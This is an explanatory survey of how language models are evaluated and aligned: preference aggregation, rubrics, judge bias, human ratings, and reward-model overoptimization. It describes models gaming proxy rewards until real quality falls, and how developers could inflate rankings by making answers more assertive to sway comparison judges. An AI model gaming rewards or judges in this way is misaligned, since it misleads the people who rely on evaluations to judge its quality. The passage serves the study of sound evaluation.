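When many people vote, P is an average over people who may want different things. Suppose three people ask which painkiller to take for a headache. Answer X recommends ibuprofen in a friendly paragraph. Answer Y is drier but warns anyone on blood thinners to avoid ibuprofen. Two readers don't take blood thinners and slightly prefer X. The third takes them and could bleed dangerously after following X. The table gives each answer's value to each reader, from 0 to 1.

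| Reader | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.63 |

If each reader votes for the answer they value more, X wins 67% of the votes, although Y has the higher average value. If the evaluator records only the majority's choice, X wins outright and the data contain no trace of the disagreement. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that many developers reduce split votes to a majority label before training a reward model.

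Converting the votes into Bradley–Terry scores doesn't recover the third reader's stake either. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each output, the scores rank outputs by their average win rate against the pool of candidates. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a smaller group values highly, which critics say rewards blandness.

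### How much average benefit can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the highest average utility (value to users) that any permitted model could deliver by the average utility that an alignment method delivers. In the painkiller example, choosing X gives a ratio of 0.63 / 0.40, or about 1.6. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations of users, and a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

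Their results assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that each user's votes follow a Bradley–Terry model of that user's own utilities u:

P(y beats y′) = σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′)))

Here β is a measure of how reliably votes follow utilities, not the penalty weight in RLHF, and it is the same for every user. At β = 4.6, a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. The analysis also considers one prompt at a time and allows an unlimited number of votes.

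As with a single noisy judge, unreliable votes preserve some information about margins. At β = 4.6, the first two readers choose X 61% of the time and the third almost never does, so X loses with 41% of the votes. At β = 20, the first two choose X 88% of the time, and X wins with 59%. The possible distortion grows with β because more reliable votes carry less information about how strongly people feel.

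Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning, which trains a model to do as well as possible against whichever permitted opponent is hardest for it. Let

D = (β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

D is close to β / 2 when β is large, and about 2.34 when β is 4.6. The table gives the distortion of each method, with and without a limit on how far the trained model may move from the starting model.

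| Method | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

RLHF and DPO share a row because they are equivalent in this setting. The upper bound of D² and the equivalence with the Borda rule assume that the two outputs in each comparison are independent draws from one distribution. If the draws are correlated, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded. Nash learning does better because its model wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the one with the highest average utility. This limits how far the model's average utility can fall below that opponent's.

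If each user votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many possible answers. To see why, suppose about 19% of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. At β = 4.6, every pair of answers splits the vote evenly, so every P is exactly one half and no choice of h can separate the answers. Yet the minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

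RLHF does not always have exponential distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential result to a mismatch between the outputs that people compared and the outputs that the starting model tends to write. Without this mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate.

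This mismatch is a problem for training, but a leaderboard doesn't have to keep any model close to a starting model, so the column without a limit applies. Gölz and colleagues apply it to Chatbot Arena, which fits the same Bradley–Terry model to votes. The top-ranked model could have an average utility about β times lower than another model on the list. The loss could be greater if the site chooses its pairs in a correlated way, and Gölz and colleagues point out that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. These are worst cases and don't show how much any real leaderboard loses.

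Their assumptions also limit how far a model's average utility can fall below a baseline's at a given win rate. At β = 4.6, a model that wins at least half of its comparisons must deliver at least 1/D of the baseline's average utility, or about 43%. A further calculation shows that the model must have the higher average utility if its win rate exceeds about 62% at β = 4.6, or about 83% at β = 20. These thresholds come from the extreme case in which a minority loses as much as possible while everyone else gains just enough to cancel the loss. A model can therefore win narrowly with a lower average utility than the baseline, but a large win may rule this out, provided that the assumptions hold and β is known.

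### Whether stakes can be compared

All of these results treat one person's 0.9 and another person's 0.5 as points on the same scale, which nobody can observe. If answer Y were worth only 0.1 to the third reader, all three readers would still prefer the same answers, but X would have the higher average, 0.40 against 0.37.

Even unlimited votes can't separate β from the difference in utility without a further assumption, because only their product affects how people vote in the formula for P. A reader who chooses twice as carefully (twice the β) therefore votes exactly like one for whom the difference in utility is twice as large. Gölz and colleagues separate the two by assuming that everyone has the same β.

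Payments are also hard to compare between people, because a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have spent, and they divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This makes labellers comparable by treating everyone's stakes as equally spread out, so someone with unusually high stakes on most prompts would lose that extra weight. They also aim to serve the developer's preferences, so they don't have to weigh one user's interests against another's.

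Counting votes equally requires no measurement of utility, which is a fair defense of win rates against anyone who claims to have calculated the average benefit. But counting votes equally is also a way of settling disagreements, and in the painkiller example it lets two mild preferences outweigh a serious injury. An evaluator can detect that danger without measuring anyone's utility, by checking how many of a model's answers leave out the warning.

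## What absolute metrics measure and where they fail

An absolute metric scores a model's output without comparing it to a competing output, but the score doesn't always mean something by itself. An accuracy of 82% on a set of arithmetic problems means that the model answered 82 of every 100 correctly. But if a judge gives a model's answers an average of 7 out of 10, the reader doesn't know what the answers got right, or whether another judge would have given them a 5. Both scores are absolute, but only the accuracy is criterion-referenced, which means that each possible value has a stated meaning.

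To interpret an absolute score, such as an average of 7, readers usually compare it with the scores the same judge gave other models.

### Correct answers

When a program or an answer key can check the output, one percentage point means one more solved problem in every hundred. Evaluators still have to decide what counts as solved. *InclusionMed* (2026) puts five medical benchmarks on the same scale of 0 to 100, but the benchmarks define success differently. PhysicianBench counts a case only if the model passes every checkpoint in it. CHI-Bench averages three runs of each case, so a model that succeeds once gets a third of the credit. Two others give partial credit within a task. A model that passed nine of ten checkpoints in every case would score 0 under the all-or-nothing rule and 90 with partial credit. *InclusionMed* also counts timeouts as failures, so a slow model can score the same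 as a wrong one.

The checker can be wrong too. A faulty test may reject a correct program, or accept one that works only on the tested cases. Even a perfect checker measures only correctness, so two correct proofs get the same mark even if students can follow only one of them. Accuracy also stops separating models once they all score near 100%.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

Safety evaluators often report the share of answers that break a written rule, for example by giving instructions for making a weapon. An increase of one percentage point means one more such answer in every hundred. The rate at which InstructGPT invented facts is the same kind of measure.

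A model can reach a harmful-answer rate of zero by refusing every request, so evaluators also need to measure the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model with 2% harmful answers and 4% needless refusals may be a better product than one with 0% and 60%, but evaluators can't see this from either rate alone.

Both rates depend on the prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts that experts wrote to provoke them, and one real request in a thousand resembles those prompts. Such requests would produce about two harmful answers per 100,000 real requests. A rate also counts a mild insult and a working bomb recipe equally unless evaluators grade severity. The count often comes from an automatic judge with a cut-off score, and a small shift in that judge's scores can change the rate considerably.

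### One HealthBench item from criteria to score

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced, applies rubrics to 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The score for a conversation is

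s = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

Meeting a criterion with negative points means that the answer has the fault it describes.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through an emergency in which a clinician's haemophilia patient is bleeding into a joint and, despite receiving clotting factor, has falling blood pressure. An assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues' company developed recommends fluids and more clotting factor but doesn't tell the clinician to call for help.

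| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific dosing for the clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. Opening with an instruction to call for help would have earned the answer 10 points and avoided the penalty, raising the score to 17/25, or 0.68. That one sentence is worth 20 points, more than the fluids and the dosing together. Here a rubric has a clear advantage over a win rate, because anyone can see what went wrong and how much weight it carries in the criteria.

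Averaging scores over conversations hides much of this detail, since good advice about exercise can offset a missed emergency. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* describes HealthBench results in which worst-case performance was a third lower and models were still unreliable in some situations, including emergencies.

The averaging rule also affects the score. Ravichandran and colleagues describe raising every negative conversation score to 0 before averaging. But *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official protocol as keeping negative scores and limiting only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1. If a model scored −0.4 on half the conversations and +0.4 on the rest, the first rule would give 0.2 and the second 0. The difference could be large on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations chosen because models do badly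 on them. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, adjusts for answer length before averaging.

Rubric points are also hard to interpret. HealthBench gives every conversation equal weight, so a 1-point criterion in a conversation with 5 positive points moves the mean more than a 10-point criterion in one with 100. The criteria are also open to dispute. *OPD Before RL* (2026) prints part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Direct advice on posture and relieving the strain earns 9 points, and telling the user to text less and make more calls earns 6. On those two criteria alone, an excellent answer about posture that never mentions phone calls scores 0.60. *OPD Before RL* therefore warns that rubric scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable. A rubric score is also much less criterion-referenced for a reader who sees only the average than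 for one who has the rubric.

### Judges' marks in different languages

A judge can score answers from 1 to 5 without a list of criteria, but the scores then depend on the judge's own standards, which may vary with things unrelated to quality.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RewardBench and professional translations of it into 22 other languages. Four language models marked each answer from 1 to 5, and four reward models also scored it. Although the content was the same, the language models' average marks varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest marks, and Italian, French and Spanish received some of the lowest. Scores were generally more generous for languages with less text on the web. Translators may have tidied up some answers, which could raise marks outside English, but this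 wouldn't easily explain why Hindi scored above French.

These judges looked reliable on the usual test, pairwise accuracy, which is how often a judge scores the better of two answers higher. Their accuracy was mostly above 90%. A judge can do this well even if it adds half a point to every Hindi answer, because the extra half point doesn't change which of two Hindi answers scores higher.

The shift therefore does little harm when two models are compared on the same Hindi prompts, whether by win rate or by difference in means. But it misleads anyone who compares a model's Hindi and French averages or applies the same safety cut-off to both languages. Zhou and colleagues set a single cut-off at the median score and counted how many answers passed in each language. With one reward model, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones passed, although the model's pairwise accuracy was 93%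 in English and 87% in Ukrainian. On a loaded question about free speech and hate speech, it ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but the worse answer failed in English with a score of −4.51 and passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

Separate cut-offs for each language would help, but software can't always identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 14 to 33 points between languages under a single cut-off, though neither is a leading model today. The cause is only partly known. Judges tended to score text higher when they were less certain about it, but language still predicted the scores after Zhou and colleagues accounted for uncertainty.

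### Marking two answers together

One possible remedy is to show the judge a second answer while still asking it to score each one. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MENLO*, using prompts in 47 language varieties. Their dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers, which people rated from 1 to 5 for one of four qualities, such as fluency or local factual accuracy. Language-model judges scored a held-out part of the data, first one answer at a time and then in pairs.

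The table shows three of the eight judges. Macro-F1 measures how well a judge's marks match people's, weighting each of the five marks equally, with a perfect score of 100. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's two marks imply the same winner, or the same tie, as people's ratings.

| Judge | Macro-F1, marked singly | Macro-F1, marked together | Preference accuracy, marked singly | Preference accuracy, marked together |
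|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 35.5 | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| o3 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 | 41.7% | 59.2% |

Marking answers together raised macro-F1 by 6.3 to 12.4 points and preference accuracy by roughly 10 to 18 points across all eight judges. It helped more than giving the judge three marked examples. A detailed rubric added 4.3 points of macro-F1 on average when judges marked answers singly, but only about 1 point when they marked them together. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a rubric or another answer to anchor its marks.

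The human raters had also seen both answers side by side, so some of the gain may come from giving the judge the same task as the people it was supposed to match. A score that depends on the other answer is no longer fully absolute, because the same answer could get a 4 beside a weak competitor and a 3 beside a strong one. An evaluator who uses this procedure should keep the second answer fixed when comparing models.

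### How noisy a judge's marks can be

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) claims that ranking answers by absolute scores is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them directly. The paper proposes a training method based on pairwise wins, so this result supports its own approach.

Their data are 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. A 14-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-14B, marked each piece five times on the same scale. It gave a 3 in 42% of cases, and its marks barely followed the experts'. The line that best predicted its marks was

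judge's mark = 2.85 + 0.028 × experts' rating

A piece the experts rated 5 therefore got about 2.99 on average, and one they rated 1 got about 2.88. Zhao and colleagues call this signal compression. To express the noise in units of the experts' scale, they divide the scatter in the judge's marks by the slope of the line:

√2 × 0.707 / 0.028 ≈ 35.7

The factor of √2 arises because ranking two pieces by their marks involves noise in both marks. For direct comparisons between pieces one point apart, the estimated noise is 7.85, which gives the ratio of 4.5.

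The ratio exaggerates the practical difference. Under the paper's noise model, 35.7 corresponds to ranking two such pieces correctly about 51% of the time and 7.85 to about 55%, both close to guessing. A slope so near zero is also hard to estimate, and doubling it would halve the ratio. For pieces four points apart, where the difference should have been obvious, direct comparison was right only 56% of the time, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.4. These results are good evidence that Qwen3-14B judged creative writing poorly by either procedure, but weak evidence about absolute marks in general. Better judges also vary when they mark the same piece again, which limits how small a difference one judge can detect.

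The effect on training was small. After 500 steps, a model trained on absolute rewards won 49.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and one trained with Elo-Evolve won 51.2%. Their MT-Bench scores were 7.79 and 7.82. The two training runs used different reward models, so even these gaps can't be attributed to the pairwise format alone.

### Human ratings and machine translation

Human raters also have their own standards. Machine translation researchers have struggled with this for years at WMT, an annual conference with a competition between translation systems. WMT's official evaluation method moved away from comparisons at about the time alignment researchers began to rely on them.

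Until 2016, WMT annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence on one screen. The organizers broke each ranking into pairs, as many as ten per screen, and discarded how far apart the translations were. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017) explain in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* that this method could also unfairly penalize a system whose translations often appeared beside strong ones.

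In 2016 the organizers tried an alternative called direct assessment. The rater sees one translation beside a human reference and rates how well it conveys the same meaning, on a slider from 0 to 100. In *Direct Assessment*, a set of slides from that year's conference, Graham (2016) reports that the two methods ranked systems similarly, with correlations between 0.920 and 0.997 for six languages translated into English and 0.975 for English into Russian. Graham conservatively estimated that direct assessment could separate the systems in half the annotation time. It also needed no bilingual raters, so the organizers could use crowd workers to rate all translation into English. WMT made it the official method in 2017.

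To correct for strict and lenient raters, WMT converted each rating to a standardized score:

z = (rating − that rater's mean) / that rater's standard deviation

After standardization, a 55 from a strict rater (mean 40, standard deviation 15) and an 85 from a lenient rater (mean 75, standard deviation 10) both become +1. This is fairer to the systems, but it removes much of what made the ratings absolute. A standardized score of 0 means average among the translations that the rater saw, so if every system improved equally by the next year, the scores would hardly change.

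Individual ratings were still unreliable. To score single sentences, the organizers averaged 15 ratings of each translation. For five language pairs they couldn't collect enough ratings, so they turned the ratings back into comparisons and kept only pairs of translations rated more than 25 points apart. For English to German, this left 3,227 of 8,140 pairs.

By 2019, some systems had scored as high as human translators or higher in direct assessment. Critics pointed out that many raters weren't translators and saw too little of the surrounding text. WMT later had professional translators mark the errors in the top systems' output, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) gives the weights: 25 for text that isn't a translation at all, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A translation with one major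 error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma scores 7.1, and lower is better. Unlike a rating of 70 on a slider, this score comes with a list of errors that another translator can check. The weights are a convention, though, and count five awkward phrases as equal to one serious mistranslation.

MQM is slow and requires experts, who may be hard to find for less widely spoken languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise in which annotators mark each error as major or minor, without classifying its type, and then give an overall score. In a test on 12 English-to-German systems and one human translation, Kocmi and colleagues found this method faster and cheaper than MQM at the same quality. WMT used it in 2024, with professional translators as annotators, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025).

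Translation is well suited to error marking because the source text determines what the output should mean. A short story has no source text, so alignment researchers can't apply the method to every task. They could still use it for summaries, answers based on a supplied document, and other tasks where a second reader can confirm an error.

### Reward-model scores and overoptimization

A reward model's score means the least by itself, because it has no natural zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged 0.

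A more serious problem is overoptimization. A reward model only approximates what people want, so past some point further training against it raises the score while the outputs get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring it with people would have required a great many labels, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played their part. Gao and colleagues called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these, and then optimized language models against the proxies. With best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

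R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = α / (2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 outputs gives d = 2 and a gold reward of 1.0, while choosing the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gold reward of 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline.

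Random error explains some of the gap between proxy scores and true quality. Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive noise. But this kind of noise would only slow improvement, not reverse it, so it can't be the whole explanation. Another plausible cause is that heavy optimization produces outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data.

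Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. No gold reward was available, so the paper used a pairwise metric to detect the failure: GPT-4's win rates against the dataset's own answers.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold reward each proxy could deliver before the decline grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If growth followed that formula exactly, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the attainable gain by only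 about 25%. With the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), but M and √M fitted much worse. They also derive that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimize, should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences, or on models trained against the proxies, because their experiments only selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model.

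A rise in the reward that a model was trained on is therefore poor evidence that the model improved. The same caution applies to rubrics, which developers now also use as training rewards. Whitehouse and colleagues used one of their trained judges as the reward model for Qwen3-4B. Human raters and language-model judges both found that its answers improved, but the gain measured by the judges was 0.6 points larger than the gain measured by the human raters.

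## When rating and comparing give different verdicts

A judge that gives one answer 6 out of 7 and another answer 5 should also prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2023, with people and a language model as judges, and found that ratings and side-by-side choices did not match for most pairs. They also found that the choice between rating and comparing could change which of two alignment methods looked better.

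Alpaca-7B, an early open model fine-tuned to follow instructions, generated five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated individual answers from 1 to 7 and, in a separate round, chose between two answers to the same instruction. Paid workers did the same for 500 of the pairs, with 13 people rating and another 13 comparing. All the judging used the same guidelines, which covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

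### Ties and reversals

Bansal and colleagues converted each pair of ratings into a choice. The higher-rated answer won, and equal ratings counted as a tie. The table shows how often these choices matched the direct comparisons.

| Outcome for a pair | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
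| Comparison ties, ratings pick a winner | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

The two procedures therefore disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, but in most of those cases one procedure produced a tie and the other a choice. Ratings often tied because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6. The comparison prompt didn't offer a tie, so Bansal and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie whenever the model contradicted its first choice.

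Outright reversals make up a small share of the table partly because ties are so common. Among pairs where both rating and comparing produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% of the time for people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise. All the answers came from one model, so many pairs were close, and people disagree about close pairs under any procedure. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the human ratings and the human comparisons was 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0/2), so people who used different procedures disagreed about as much as people who used the same one. The procedure probably still has some effect, because the second figure compares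 three workers' combined verdicts on each side, which should be steadier than one worker's, but the 60% figure overstates that effect.

The workers' explanations suggest how the procedure affects their judgments. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling" and naming each of two people only once. Neither answer contained a blank. The first was a short question about which person is better at peeling oranges, and the second was a longer story about two people sharing orange juice. Raters checked each answer against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. Workers who compared the two preferred the second by two votes to one, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters rewarding dense answers and comparers rewarding accuracy, so individual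 examples like this one don't establish a general pattern.

Verdicts may depend more on whether annotators see both answers together than on whether they score them or pick the better one. When annotators rated both answers from 1 to 7 side by side, the results disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as direct choices did. Whitehouse and colleagues also found that judges score answers differently when they see two together.

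### Each procedure favours its own training data

Bansal and colleagues then used GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback to train two reward models, one on the ratings and one on the comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. Workers judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, using both rating and comparison. To get a win rate from the ratings, the researchers counted the higher-rated answer as the winner and equal ratings as half a win.

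When people compared answers directly, the starting model won 33.9% of the time against the baseline, the rating-trained method 39.2% and the comparison-trained method 45.1%. The two methods gained 5.3 and 11.2 points over the starting model. When people rated answers instead, the rating-trained method gained more, with 5.0 points to the comparison-trained method's 4.3.

The second gap, 0.7 points, is about four prompts out of 553. The standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is roughly

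√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.42 and n = 553, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. If the two methods' results were independent, the difference between them would have a 95% interval of about ±5.8 points. The 0.7-point gap is far too small to distinguish from zero, and the 5.9-point gap under direct comparison is barely large enough. Ties and shared prompts probably make the true interval narrower, but no plausible adjustment would make the 0.7-point gap meaningful.

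The human results therefore suggest that the comparison-trained method leads when people compare answers, with no detectable difference between the methods when people rate them. They don't show that ratings favour the rating-trained method. The lead changes by 6.6 points between the two procedures, but on the same assumption that change has an interval of about ±8 points, which includes zero.

Three further experiments, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, support the same conclusion. In the first, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on the answers that each reward model selected. In the second, they again used best-of-64 sampling, but with a smaller reward model. In the third, they converted the ratings into pairs before training so that both reward models had the same training objective. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003.

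| Experiment | Evaluation | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | Comparisons | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | Ratings | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Smaller reward model | Comparisons | 43.9% | 47.3% |
| Smaller reward model | Ratings | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Ratings converted to pairs | Comparisons | 45.0% | 47.3% |
| Ratings converted to pairs | Ratings | 46.0% | 42.0% |

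In all three experiments, each procedure favours the method trained on its own kind of data. The experiments aren't independent, because they share the same feedback and test prompts, and the last two appear to share the same comparison-trained method. GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied the training feedback, so a method could do well by learning the quirks of its ratings or choices. The human evaluation avoids that problem but is too small to be conclusive. Methods probably do have an advantage when the evaluation matches the kind of feedback they were trained on, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

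If evaluating by direct comparison favors models trained on comparisons, win rates could overstate the lead of DPO and RLHF, which usually learn from comparisons, over supervised fine-tuning or methods that learn from ratings. Repeating the evaluation with ratings is an inexpensive way to check.

### Fifty repeats of the same question

Part of any disagreement between rating and comparing comes from judges giving different verdicts when they repeat the same judgment. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The models also rated each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

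Yagubyan defines a pair's flip rate as the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The mean flip rate was 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, or 13.6% overall. The medians were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of difficult pairs accounted for most of the flips. For each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20%. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's output, lowered the means to 2.8% and 7.9%. In a test on 10 of the tasks, paraphrasing the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

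The two answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points when GPT-4o-mini rated them and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did, yet the same judges usually picked a winner when they compared the answers. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate a difference in quality or even make one appear where none exists.

The data support a weaker conclusion. Both models' answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scores could barely show which was better. Yagubyan also tests only for an overall difference across the 29 tasks, and would find no difference if one model were clearly better on half the tasks and the other on the rest.

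The individual gaps look more informative. A single mark varied between repeats with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 marks has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/50), or 0.12. If the answers in every pair were equally good, the average gap would be about 0.10 by chance. The observed gaps are two to four times that, which suggests the judges detected small differences in at least some pairs. A judge that consistently detects the same small difference will always choose the same winner.

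The marks were unstable too. About 45% of the variance in scores came from marking the same answers repeatedly, so the flips don't show that comparing is less reliable than marking. Yagubyan chose close pairs as a stress test, and a benchmark with clearer differences should produce fewer flips. The two judges came from one provider, and GPT-4o-mini had also written one answer in every pair.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

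Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel out random flips, but not a consistent preference for a certain style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges are more easily swayed by style when comparing answers than when scoring each one separately.

Tripathi and colleagues started with pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer in one of three styles, with instructions to change only the tone and keep any factual errors. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. The judges were four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the average flip rates.

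| Style of the rewritten answer | Judge compares two answers | Judge marks each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy and complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Very polite and agreeable | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges were not reliably more resistant. When comparing, the larger Qwen model flipped less often than the smaller one (32.3% versus 38.0%), but the larger Llama model flipped more often (37.8% versus 32.8%).

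These figures probably overstate the effect of style alone. o3-mini is a much stronger writer than some of the models that produced the original answers, such as LLaMA-13B, so even a neutral rewrite might have made an answer clearer. The flip rates don't correct for this. Marks may also flip less than comparisons because they are less sensitive. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but it also couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

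A second experiment addresses the objection about sensitivity. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to assess only whether the answers followed the rules. When both answers followed all three, the judges gave them equal marks in 85% to 93% of pairs. In direct comparisons, the same judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties and a tie was the correct verdict.

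Tripathi and colleagues then had the two larger judges assess pairs in which one answer broke some of the rules. Both rating and comparing generally identified the better answer. Making the rule-breaking answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of the comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two rules, but had little effect on the ratings. The ratings therefore reflected broken rules but were largely unaffected by tone. This is better evidence than the flip rates, though it concerns formatting rules and may not extend to essay quality.

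Developers could exploit this weakness by making a model's answers more assertive. When Tripathi and colleagues did this with the three lowest-ranked models, the models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, but their positions shifted less in a ranking based on absolute scores.

### Answers that look better than they are

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy instead of flips, using LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't follow it. For instance, one instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists many applications, such as self-driving cars and fraud detection, without developing any of them.

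They also tested the judges on two sets of ordinary pairs, from MT-Bench and the chat portion of RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label.

| Judge | Adversarial, marked | Adversarial, compared | MT-Bench, marked | MT-Bench, compared | RewardBench, marked | RewardBench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
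| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Marking was more accurate than comparing on the adversarial pairs but less accurate on the ordinary ones. When GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the adversarial pairs, it was right only 36.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two procedures shrinks to about 2 points, or 6 of 319 pairs. A strong judge may therefore lose very little accuracy by comparing, even on pairs designed to fool it.

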